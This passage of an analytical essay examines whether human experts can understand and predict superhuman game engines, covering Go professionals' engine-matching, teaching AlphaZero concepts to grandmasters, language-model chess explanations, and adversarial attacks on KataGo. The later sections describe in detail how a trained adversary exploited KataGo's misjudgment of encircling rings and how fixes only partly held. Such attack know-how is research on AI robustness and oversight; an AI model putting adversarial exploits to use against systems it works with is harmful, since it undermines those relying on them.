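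Professionals' lack of improvement after move 60 does not show that they understood nothing. People may be able to learn the most from engines in the opening. An engine's evaluation of a certain corner exchange as bad applies to thousands of games, whereas its recommended move in a middle-game fight may depend on calculations that apply to only one position. On this view, the pattern in the data comes from the nature of the game, not from lazy study. This is a reasonable alternative explanation, but it would still leave players unable to predict what the engine will do in the most complicated positions.

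Copying without understanding is also not new. Go players have always imitated openings that a leading master used successfully, and many worked out the reasons only later, if at all. A player can't ask an engine to explain, as they could in principle ask a master, but an engine provides far more examples to learn from.

Shin, Kim and Kim had credited players' improvement to the open-source programs' display of their reasoning. The essayist Karlsson thinks the number of examples may be what matters. He suggests that players improved by taking in large numbers of engine moves and bypassing reasoning, which may have been holding them back. His evidence is his impression that Go players on online forums mostly used the display to find their biggest mistakes. Those forums consist largely of amateurs, but the professional Michael Redmond explores the engine's alternatives at length on his streams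 and relates them to similar positions he has known.

Karlsson's idea describes something between memorising and reasoning. A person who has seen enough examples can develop an intuition that works in new positions without being able to justify it, as the backgammon player Natanzon seems to have done. Such an intuition would count as a predictive model if it kept working in unfamiliar positions. But if Go players had developed one, one would expect some benefit in the middle game, where they have also seen many engine moves, and the loss-per-move data show none.

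Players could test whether they have memorised or understood the engine's play by predicting its moves before seeing them. With very little effort, they could use a few hundred positions from after move 60 to see whether their predictions were improving.

### More unsettled positions

The best evidence that something has changed beyond the opening comes from a measure of style. Cerioli and colleagues examined how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. A fight in one corner hardly affects the rest of the board when both players have secured their groups, but when several groups are unsettled, one move can threaten two at once, making it difficult to settle any of them separately.

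To measure this, they used KataGo, an engine that can estimate for every point on the board who will end up owning it. They added a stone for the player to move at a random empty point, recorded how the estimates shifted, and repeated this many times. The strength of the link between two groups, or between a group and a contested area, is

w = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δ₁Δ₂| × √(E₁E₂) / 19

Here d is the distance between them, and L is a length that shrinks as the board fills. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the shifts in their estimated ownership, so the link is strong if the two estimates consistently shift in the same direction or in opposite directions. E₁ and E₂ adjust for how close a group is to being captured, or for the size of the contested area.

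Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all these links, and it grows when many strong links occur together. If the only two groups on the board have a link of 0.1, the tension is 0.1. If five groups all have links of 0.1 with one another, it is 0.4. For each four-year period, Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 games per period.

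Tension stayed fairly level from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has remained high since. Since 2016, professionals have come close to Leela Zero's level of tension, which is slightly higher in the middle game. The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, and Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with Crazy Stone and other early programs that searched by sampling continuations. Those programs were far weaker than professionals, so it is not clear why professionals would have learned from them. A change in fashion or in the mix of tournaments could have started the rise, and AlphaGo may then have accelerated it.

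Games between beginners have more tension than games with random moves, because beginners fight in close contact and leave weak groups everywhere. Tension then falls as amateurs improve. Cerioli and colleagues reasonably argue that general improvement cannot explain the rise among professionals, since it would have lowered tension. They conclude that professionals have adopted a style closer to the engines' and have stopped simplifying positions too early.

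The measure never compares a professional's move with the engine's choice in the same position, so a similar style on this measure doesn't imply similar moves. Two players can each keep five groups unsettled while disagreeing about almost every move. A professional who has learned that engines leave groups unsettled can predict that the next engine game will look complicated, but may still be unable to predict the engine's moves.

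Even in style, professionals resemble engines only partly. They moved closer to engines mainly because their games now contain more captures. They also play slightly nearer to the previous move, and more often in contact with enemy stones, than professionals did before 2016. A mixed group of programs from computer tournaments did the opposite on both measures, although Leela Zero stayed close to the human values.

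Still, the finding complicates the case that professionals have learned nothing useful for the middle game. If positions after move 50 are harder than they used to be, and players lose no more per move in them than before, then players must have become better at handling them. Cerioli and colleagues found that human error rates in balanced positions rise steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while those of the tournament programs seem to stay low.

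This argument depends on tension being a good measure of difficulty, and the data do not show whether it is. The change could also begin in the opening. AlphaGo's version of the 3-3 invasion left the corner slightly unsettled, and a professional who memorises such sequences, with or without understanding them, will reach the middle game with more of the board unsettled. Comparing professionals' loss per move before and after 2016 in positions of equal tension would help to distinguish memorisation from understanding.

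### Shin Jinseo's 37.5%

Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, matches the engine on 37.5% of his moves, compared with an average of 28.5%, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Both percentages come from Korean Baduk League data, according to Live in the Future; the league is Korea's professional team competition. Diplo's *How AI changed the way Go players think* gives his rate as over 37%. The newspaper also reports that Shin spends more than ten hours a day with engines.

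These figures are not comparable with the 40% in the study of games since 1950. If they were, the average professional of the past seventy years would have matched the engine more often than Shin Jinseo does today, even though most professionals in that period never saw a strong engine. Professionals as a group would also have moved away from engines, whereas Choi and colleagues found that they had moved closer.

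The most likely explanation is that the figures cover different parts of the game. The 40% figure covers only the first 60 moves, and players cited in Griffin (2026), *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, say that the first 50 moves often match the engine's suggestions. If the league's figures cover whole games, they include the long middle game, where agreement is probably lower. A player who matched the engine on 40% of the first 60 moves and 25% of the next 180 would average just under 29%, almost exactly the league's average.

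Changing the engine or its search time could also shift a match rate by several percentage points, since two settings of the same chess engine agreed on only 69% of moves. The newspaper does not report which engine produced the league's figures, how long it searched, or whether the figures exclude forced moves.

The gap of nine percentage points between Shin Jinseo and the average is more informative, provided the same method produced both numbers. It suggests that he plays more like the engine than his colleagues do, but it doesn't show how much of this he learned from engines, because a stronger player will find more of the best moves anyway. 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, reports that Lee Sedol, who thinks learning from AI raises people's ability quickly, called the difference between himself and Shin Jinseo one of heaven and earth. Some of that difference presumably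 comes from talent rather than from learning with AI.

A match rate of 37.5% may understate the share of the engine's moves he could predict, since he may recognise the engine's choice but prefer a move he can handle better. He had good reason to do this in his handicap match against KataGo, which he won 2–1, according to Lantz in *go lives*. Michelle Kim reported in MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that even he and other top players do not understand all of the engine's moves. One of them, a professional also named Kim, said the engine seemed to be "thinking in a higher dimension", in a passage that towforce (2026) quoted on a chess programming forum, in *Article*.

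## Teaching grandmasters an engine's concepts, 2022 to 2026

Players who study with an engine usually pick their own positions and must work out what its moves have in common. A teacher would choose examples that illustrate one idea. Researchers have tried to teach chess this way by searching inside an engine for ideas that people lack and showing grandmasters examples of them. If this works, the limits seen among Go professionals may come from how they studied rather than from what experts can learn.

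The attempt built on evidence that a self-taught engine shares some human ideas. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used positions from 100,000 human games to look for familiar concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, in the activity of AlphaZero's network. They detected many of them, although AlphaZero had trained without any human games. But they could find only concepts they had defined in advance, and detecting a concept in the network does not show that it affects the engine's moves.

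### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers. Layer 19, one of the two layers they used, produces 16,384. The researchers represent a concept as a direction, which is a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

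They found directions by using AlphaZero's search, which settles on one continuation and rejects others that it rates clearly worse. If AlphaZero prefers the chosen continuation because it leads to more of something, the right direction should give that continuation a higher score at every step. They therefore look for the weights v that

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

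Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity after t moves of the chosen continuation, z⁻(t) is its activity after t moves of a rejected one, and v · z is the score. Keeping the total weight small pushes most of the weights to zero, which makes it likelier that the direction captures a single idea. (The inequality needs a margin in practice, since weights that were all zero would satisfy it.)

Suppose the network produced only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) after the chosen move and (2, 3, 4) after a rejected one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 would score the two moves 5 and 3, so this direction would qualify. Many directions can satisfy a single comparison, so Schut and colleagues compared the chosen continuation with several rejected ones that branched off at different points. They reversed the inequality where AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something.

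### Choosing which concepts to teach

Many directions found this way are useless for teaching, because they apply to only one position or describe something players already know. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. They then filtered the concepts in two ways.

The researchers first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They collected example positions in which the concept's direction also separated AlphaZero's chosen continuation from a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The concept examples helped it more, and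 a small set of them improved it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which its activity varied for each set. They kept a concept if a combination of the AlphaZero directions reproduced it more accurately than a combination of the grandmaster directions. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every thousand would survive both filters.

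Some independent evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. At layer 19 of its network, it took 8,269 independent directions to describe AlphaZero's games and 7,857 to describe human games. The positions themselves were about equally varied, so the difference arises inside the network. But the novelty filter shows only that an idea is poorly represented in human games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them. A grandmaster might know the idea but rarely get to play it.

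### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four unlabeled concepts. The players first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or final test.

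In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first and retreated to e3 only after a black pawn advanced to h6 to attack it. This matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

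Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster assigned this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change (percentage points) |
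|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because any 13 whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

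The larger problem is that the experiment had no control group, because every player studied AlphaZero's solutions. The program that served as the pupil did have a control, which used random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without an equivalent for the grandmasters, nobody can tell whether they learned the particular concepts or would have improved as much by studying any difficult AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but suggest that such experienced players are less likely to need a reminder to look for unusual moves. That is reasonable, but a player who solves none of twelve puzzles and then sees twelve surprising answers has still learned what kind of puzzle to expect.

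The study's design makes the general explanation more likely, because to learn the concepts a player had to sort twelve unlabelled examples into three groups and then work out what the four examples in each group had in common. The program that trained on concept examples also got better at random positions, so its improvement wasn't limited to the concept. Schut and colleagues could have distinguished between the explanations by giving each grandmaster some test puzzles on concepts taught to a different grandmaster. If scores on those puzzles had risen as much as scores on the rest, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero's style or about the test, but not the concepts.

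### Whether they could predict AlphaZero

This experiment is closer to a test of prediction than tournament players' match rates are. The grandmasters chose a move in positions they had not studied before seeing AlphaZero's move, and by the last phase they knew that AlphaZero's move counted as correct.

A player could score higher on these puzzles without having learned to predict AlphaZero. All the puzzles came from positions where a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed with a stronger one, and in the published examples the natural human move is wrong. A player who learned only to distrust the first move that came to mind would therefore do better. The same habit would make the player's predictions worse in an ordinary game, where grandmasters and engines agree on more than half of the moves. Adding positions where AlphaZero plays the obvious move would test whether a player can tell when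 it will play a surprising one.

Even after studying examples of the same concepts, four of the best players in the world missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time. Before study, they chose it 25% of the time, close to the 30% rate that Regan and Biswas found for players rated about 2700 on moves whose merit shows only in a deep search. Teaching may therefore have helped with the moves that experts find hardest to predict.

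Recording one move per puzzle also gives only a crude measure of what a player expects. A player who ranked AlphaZero's move second would score no better than one who never considered it. If the players had given probabilities, a scoring rule could have distinguished these players and shown whether their confidence was justified. The players called the ideas "clever" and in one case a "very nice idea which is hard to spot", but as in Go, recognising a good move is easier than finding it.

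Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it did not choose them. Go professionals have been able to do this with open-source tools since 2017. An experiment that gave players both selected examples and a chance to try their own moves against the engine would better test what teaching can achieve. It should also retest the players after some months, because nobody knows how long these gains lasted.

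### Shared concepts in Chess960

A concept that a player shares with an engine helps with prediction only if it still applies in unfamiliar positions. The grandmasters' puzzles all came from standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested a network's concepts in Chess960, the version with shuffled starting pieces. The network, which is not AlphaZero, has 270 million parameters and uses no search. It is rated about 2750 in standard chess but plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level.

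They chose six human concepts, including knight outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns cannot easily drive a knight away) and control of the centre. For each concept, they trained detectors on the network's activity in standard positions. They then tested the detectors on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled, 40 for each concept.

The most accurate type of detector, a direction much like those of Schut and colleagues, averaged 82% accuracy in standard chess and 74% in Chess960. Accuracy fell from 84% to 72% on knight outposts and from 77% to 73% on control of the centre. Across all concepts and detector types, accuracy fell by about 1 to 12 percentage points, less than the 10–20% stated in the paper's summary.

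Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of an abstract understanding of the concepts. However, the detectors may partly explain the result. A detector trained on standard chess may have learned to recognise the pawn structures that usually come with an outpost, and these are rarer after a shuffled start. Training detectors on Chess960 alone brought no consistent improvement, but they had only 40 examples per concept to learn from, so this does not rule out the explanation.

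They also found that the concepts became harder to detect deeper in the network. Detection accuracy was typically 70–85% in the early layers and 50–65% by the fifteenth of 18. They describe the later layers as increasingly alien. This decline may not hold for chess networks generally, since McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts remained just as detectable in AlphaZero's later layers.

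The shared concepts thus seem to weaken in unfamiliar positions without disappearing. The network's play deteriorates far more than the detectors' accuracy, so a player who could read its concepts perfectly might still fail to predict its moves. An outpost also looks the same to a grandmaster in either version of chess, so the player could not tell from the board that the network's counterpart of the idea had become less reliable.

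### Explaining moves in words

The grandmasters received moves with no explanation in words. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand has said that players can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". Language models can easily write explanations. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (October 2026), Press and Golubev tested whether those explanations hold in positions other than the ones they were written for.

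Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish's best move keeps a modest advantage and an alternative loses it. They used Stockfish to generate continuations after each move. They then gave a language model four positions that followed from the good move and four that followed from the weaker one, and prompted it to find a motif, a feature present in the first group and absent from the second. The model wrote each motif as a short program that returns true or false, so that they could check it on new positions automatically.

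A feature can easily separate eight positions by accident. In one example, Black had a pawn on d6 in every good position and in none of the bad ones, but the pawn had little to do with the advantage. Press and Golubev therefore added "nearby negatives". They followed a good continuation for several moves, then replaced a later move with one that lost the advantage. The resulting position looks much like the good ones, so an accidental feature is usually still there. A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on eight new good positions, eight bad ones and eight nearby negatives.

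Eight language models did badly when asked for motifs directly, with average scores from 3.1% for Claude Fable 5 to 17.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Many of their motifs were accidental, such as one that checked only whether each side had a queen and at least one rook.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has a language model find general motifs before it explains any particular move. The model proposes a motif, and BinProp checks how often it is true in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap exceeds one point and the motif does not largely duplicate a better one. The model then receives the results and proposes again, for 100 rounds. To explain a move, BinProp looks for motifs that fit the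 positions following it but not those following the alternative move. It ranks these motifs by their fit multiplied by their gap between winning and losing positions, and a language model puts the top few into words.

BinProp raised the average score over the eight models from 7.9% to 23.5%. Fable 5 went from the lowest score to the highest, 29.6%. All eight also improved at Go, where the best reached 31.4%. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because each is the lowest of three accuracies. A program that tossed a coin for every board would average about 35%, while a motif that classified all the good and bad positions correctly but every nearby negative incorrectly would get zero. The comparison between methods is more meaningful. Sets of motifs with higher scores also matched Stockfish's choice between two continuations more often.

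Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred BinProp's 60% of the time. The margin of error runs from 49% to 71%, so this could be due to chance. Press and Golubev did not test whether the explanations helped the players play or predict better.

BinProp finds features that tend to accompany an advantage. It does not use Stockfish's internal computations, and its explanations are not meant to reproduce the engine's reasoning. The features may help a player guess the engine's evaluation, but the engine may have chosen the move for another reason. Being ahead in material separates winning from losing positions better than almost any other motif, but a player who relied on it would misjudge every fortress, where the side with less material can hold a draw.

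*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) tested whether explanations help people choose moves. Thirty university students, mostly club-level or weaker, solved puzzles with no explanation, with a plan from a chess manual, or with a plan a language model had written from Stockfish's analysis. Their score was the win probability Stockfish gave them at the end. In the harder version, the opponent could make any of Stockfish's top three replies, and the score was based on the reply the student handled worst.

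| Opponent's replies | No plan | Human-written plan | Machine-written plan | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reply only | 45% | 57% | 60% | 72% |
| Worst of three replies | 44% | 53% | 51% | 72% |

The machine-written plans added 15 percentage points when the opponent played as expected, but only about 8 when it could deviate. They worked best on the line they described, much as memorised joseki do. The benefit of the human-written plans fell less, from 12 points to 9. The students were following instructions for the puzzle in front of them, so the study does not show that they learned anything they could use elsewhere.

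Cui and colleagues also tried giving only the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", but to language models instead of people. The stronger model, o3, scored 62% with no help, 61% with the concept names and 85% with Stockfish's lines. A weaker model scored 20% with no help, 32% with the names and 60% with the lines.

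## Who found the engines' weaknesses, 2016 to 2024

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts saw only positions in which the researchers counted AlphaZero's move as correct. Anyone who relies on an engine also needs to predict when it will be wrong. The best-known case of a professional catching a stronger engine's mistake is Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo, in game four of their 2016 match.

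### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee had lost the first three games, and AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth. At move 78 Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and Lee won after 180 moves, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Someone following AlphaGo's own estimate of its winning chances would not have noticed the mistake for eight moves. WFDD's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores Win Against Computer* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that the estimate was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87.

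Michael Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant" and said it enabled Lee to win. Other players soon doubted that it should have worked. In a forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, one player argued that AlphaGo should have replied on the neighbouring point. Another noted that Gu Li and Ke Jie had both discussed the move on video without covering that reply. KataGo's analysis later supported these doubts. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), AlphaGo would have kept a comfortable lead with the right reply. So the move succeeded only because AlphaGo answered it badly, and Gu Li and Ke Jie, two of the world's best players, may have overlooked the right answer too.

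It is unclear whether Lee foresaw the mistake. The Korean commentator Song Taegon suggested that Lee had learned to read AlphaGo. Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) notes that the game resembled an earlier one in which Lee had made a key error, so he may have benefited from seeing AlphaGo play similar positions. But if Lee judged the wedge as Redmond did, he expected it to work against any reply and was not counting on a mistake. He also lost the fifth game.

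A simpler explanation is that Lee was behind and looked for complications, as a strong player would against a human. AlphaGo's network had reportedly put the chance of a human playing move 78 at about 1 in 10,000, so its search may have explored the move only a little. This suggests that AlphaGo may have been vulnerable to moves its network rated as unlikely. Lee could not have identified such moves directly, because he had no access to the network's estimates.

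### An attack on encircling groups

Go players call the empty points next to a group of stones its liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Beginners learn to judge a group's safety this way, and engines seemed to do it almost perfectly.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) searched for errors by training a program against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest engine available to the public. The program learned only from its own moves. To choose a move, it used KataGo's network to estimate how KataGo would reply, which no human player can do. It started against weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

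Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited a technicality by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass and so end the game while behind on points. In a sample of 250 of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. To prevent this, they restricted when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary.

The new adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

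| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary otherwise plays so poorly that human amateurs beat it.

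More search helped KataGo, but the adversary partly compensated by setting slower traps. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games in which KataGo searched little with 25 in which it searched 10 million positions a move. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game when it searched little, and 8.4 moves after when it searched more. Players had used slow attacks against early chess computers for the same reason, to keep the danger further ahead than the computer could search.

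### What KataGo misjudged

David Wu, who created KataGo, explained the error in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. In each layer of KataGo's network, a point on the board can exchange information only with its neighbours. The network can still count the liberties of a long chain of stones by passing a running total along it. If the total from the east is three and the next stone has one liberty of its own, the total passed to the west is four.

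This method works when the chain has ends. If the chain forms a large ring, the total can travel around it repeatedly, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times. KataGo therefore greatly overestimates the ring's safety and plays elsewhere. As evidence, Wu edited positions to break the ring, and the error disappeared even if the group inside remained surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right. He also thought KataGo had never learned a better method because large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, which gave it too few examples in self-play.

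A later experiment suggests that the rarity of such positions matters more than how the network passes information. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go engine on a transformer, a network design that lets distant points exchange information directly. A new adversary still beat it in 78% of games with the same kind of trick. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that would expose its mistakes.

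### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving it handicaps of 3, 5 and 9 stones. Wang and colleagues note that a professional with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to anyone.

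Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes Pelrine saying the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. He had to build the inner group, let the engine surround it, and close the outer ring, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

He also used it to beat Leela Zero, which was searching 100,000 positions a move. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman engine. An experienced Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the research, plausibly attributed these low win rates to the adversary having memorised KataGo's habits. It often left weaknesses in its own position that KataGo would not exploit but another engine might. Human players who used the trick generally fixed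 those weaknesses once they were winning.

So the adversary had learned something closer to local heuristics about one opponent, while Pelrine understood the error well enough to predict it in a different engine. A supervisor would want this kind of predictive model, but Pelrine acquired it only after a program had found the error and produced many examples for him to see.

### Whether professionals had missed it

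KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for analysis. Wang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before they did. Professionals may still have learned something about where engines fail from their years of study.

Wu wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, that people had first found the weakness with rings earlier, "in like 2020 or 2021". He had tested the engines Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo, and they made the same mistakes. In another thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, he said the adversary was the first program built to aim for such positions, though Wang and colleagues had not known about the weakness when they trained it.

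Wu's forum profile lists his strength as "maybe 2d", a respectable amateur level far below a professional's. He had an advantage because he could inspect KataGo's forecast of who would own each point, change one stone and see how the forecast changed. Professionals could use the same engine but had little reason to run such experiments.

Players had learned to anticipate other errors. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Beginners learn to follow ladders, but engines often misjudged them. One participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion among online players, mentions specialists who could force Leela Zero into a losing ladder. KataGo avoids the problem because Wu added a separate calculation for ladders.

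Another known weakness was the "flying dagger", an extremely complicated joseki. In *CGOS source on github* (2021), a mailing-list discussion, Wu estimated that perhaps 30% of games between some pairs of engines entered it, and that one side could consistently play into a blind spot. He corrected KataGo by training it on many variations. Tseng and colleagues' transformer engine had no such training. The professional Ryan Li beat it in a game that began with the flying dagger, then lost a rematch without that opening. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, says the old weakness seems to have reappeared. Li's win suggests that knowledge of one engine's errors can help against an engine nobody has studied, though one win is little evidence and he may have chosen the opening for other reasons.

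Professionals study engines mainly to beat other people. The flying dagger is useful for that, but the ring attack is not, because a human opponent would see the danger. Wu estimates that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years, and it is usually news. Chess players, by contrast, learned to distrust engines in fortresses because fortresses occur in their own games.

Amateurs copied the attack quickly, which also supports the view that professionals had not looked for it. After Wang and colleagues published their work, one online player posted a win against a KataGo program that searched 50 positions a move, and a player of modest club strength also reported success. Carrying out the attack evidently required less skill than finding it. The record therefore shows that people can use an engine for years, often with great benefit, without meeting one of its largest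 errors, but not that professionals tried to find this one and failed.

Specialists who did consider whether such errors existed disagreed. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, recalls in the comments on the same summary that about half the people who approached him thought he was extremely unlikely to find one. The other half thought it was too obvious that such weaknesses existed to need demonstrating. Both groups were usually very confident. Gleave thought weaknesses were likely but didn't know how hard they would be to find.

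The researchers started from one human insight. A colleague, Michael Dennis, had built a board position that Black can always win by connecting groups whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Gleave told Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, that this convinced the team that KataGo had major blind spots, and that finding an attack afterwards "wasn't that hard". Even so, after blocking the passing trick, the team considered cancelling the next training run, and let it continue only because they had idle computers. The adversary began to win a few days later.

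### How far the repairs worked

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with rings, many of which he had prepared by hand. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions a move.

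Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds, and the other was the transformer. The table shows the results of new adversaries that used the ring attack.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
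| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the network from the nine rounds when the network searched 512 positions a move, but 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack was also easy, but a slightly different ring, with a larger outline or a smaller group inside, could defeat the defence again. People can barely tell these variations apart and find them all about equally easy to defend against.

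Tseng and colleagues also found that KataGo's December 2023 network would give away two stones in a position where the rules forbade the recapture it needed, an error that involved no ring. An adversary that tried to exploit this won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but far fewer when it searched more.

Later results broadly supported Wu's forecast about the repairs to KataGo. Soon after the news of Pelrine's wins, he wrote that it had improved mainly in positions close to the capture, and he expected it to remain "quite exploitable" by players who made the capture inevitable much earlier. His forecast followed from his account of how the network learns, in which knowledge spreads backwards from the final positions over many rounds of training. A commenter on the summary of the research thought that new training would almost certainly solve the problem, but it had not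 done so by May 2024.

The attack has become harder for people to carry out. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand in March 2024, in a game where the network had almost no search. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the technique as difficult for humans to learn and says it requires more precision when the engine searches more. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers have continued to train it and have added support for transformers, but the results above give little reason to think that a transformer alone would remove the weakness. Shin Jinseo's wins against KataGo in 2026 did not exploit this weakness.

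### Repeated play against OpenAI Five and Libratus

Two contests outside board games tested whether people could find a program's weaknesses just by playing it many times. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Early in training, it fought too many large battles and fell behind if opponents avoided them. It later learned to avoid large battles and gather resources when it was behind, though it still relied heavily on large battles. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days to see whether unusual tactics could beat it consistently.

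According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, counting abandoned games as wins for the program. OpenAI Five lost 42 games, to 29 teams.

Since 29 teams won 42 games, at least one team won more than once. Teams played an average of about 2.3 games each, so repeat wins would be rare if every team had the same 0.6% chance in each game. Some teams must have been much stronger than the rest, played far more games, or found something that worked repeatedly. Only the last would show that they had learned to predict the program's errors, but the totals are consistent with all three. The event let thousands of teams each try a different idea against what was presumably the same program throughout, but more than 99% of them never won.

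Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, faced only four opponents, but they were specialists with time to study it. In January 2017 Dong Kim, Jason Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against it over 20 days. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports a $200,000 prize fund. Kim and Les had helped beat an earlier program, Claudico, in 2015.

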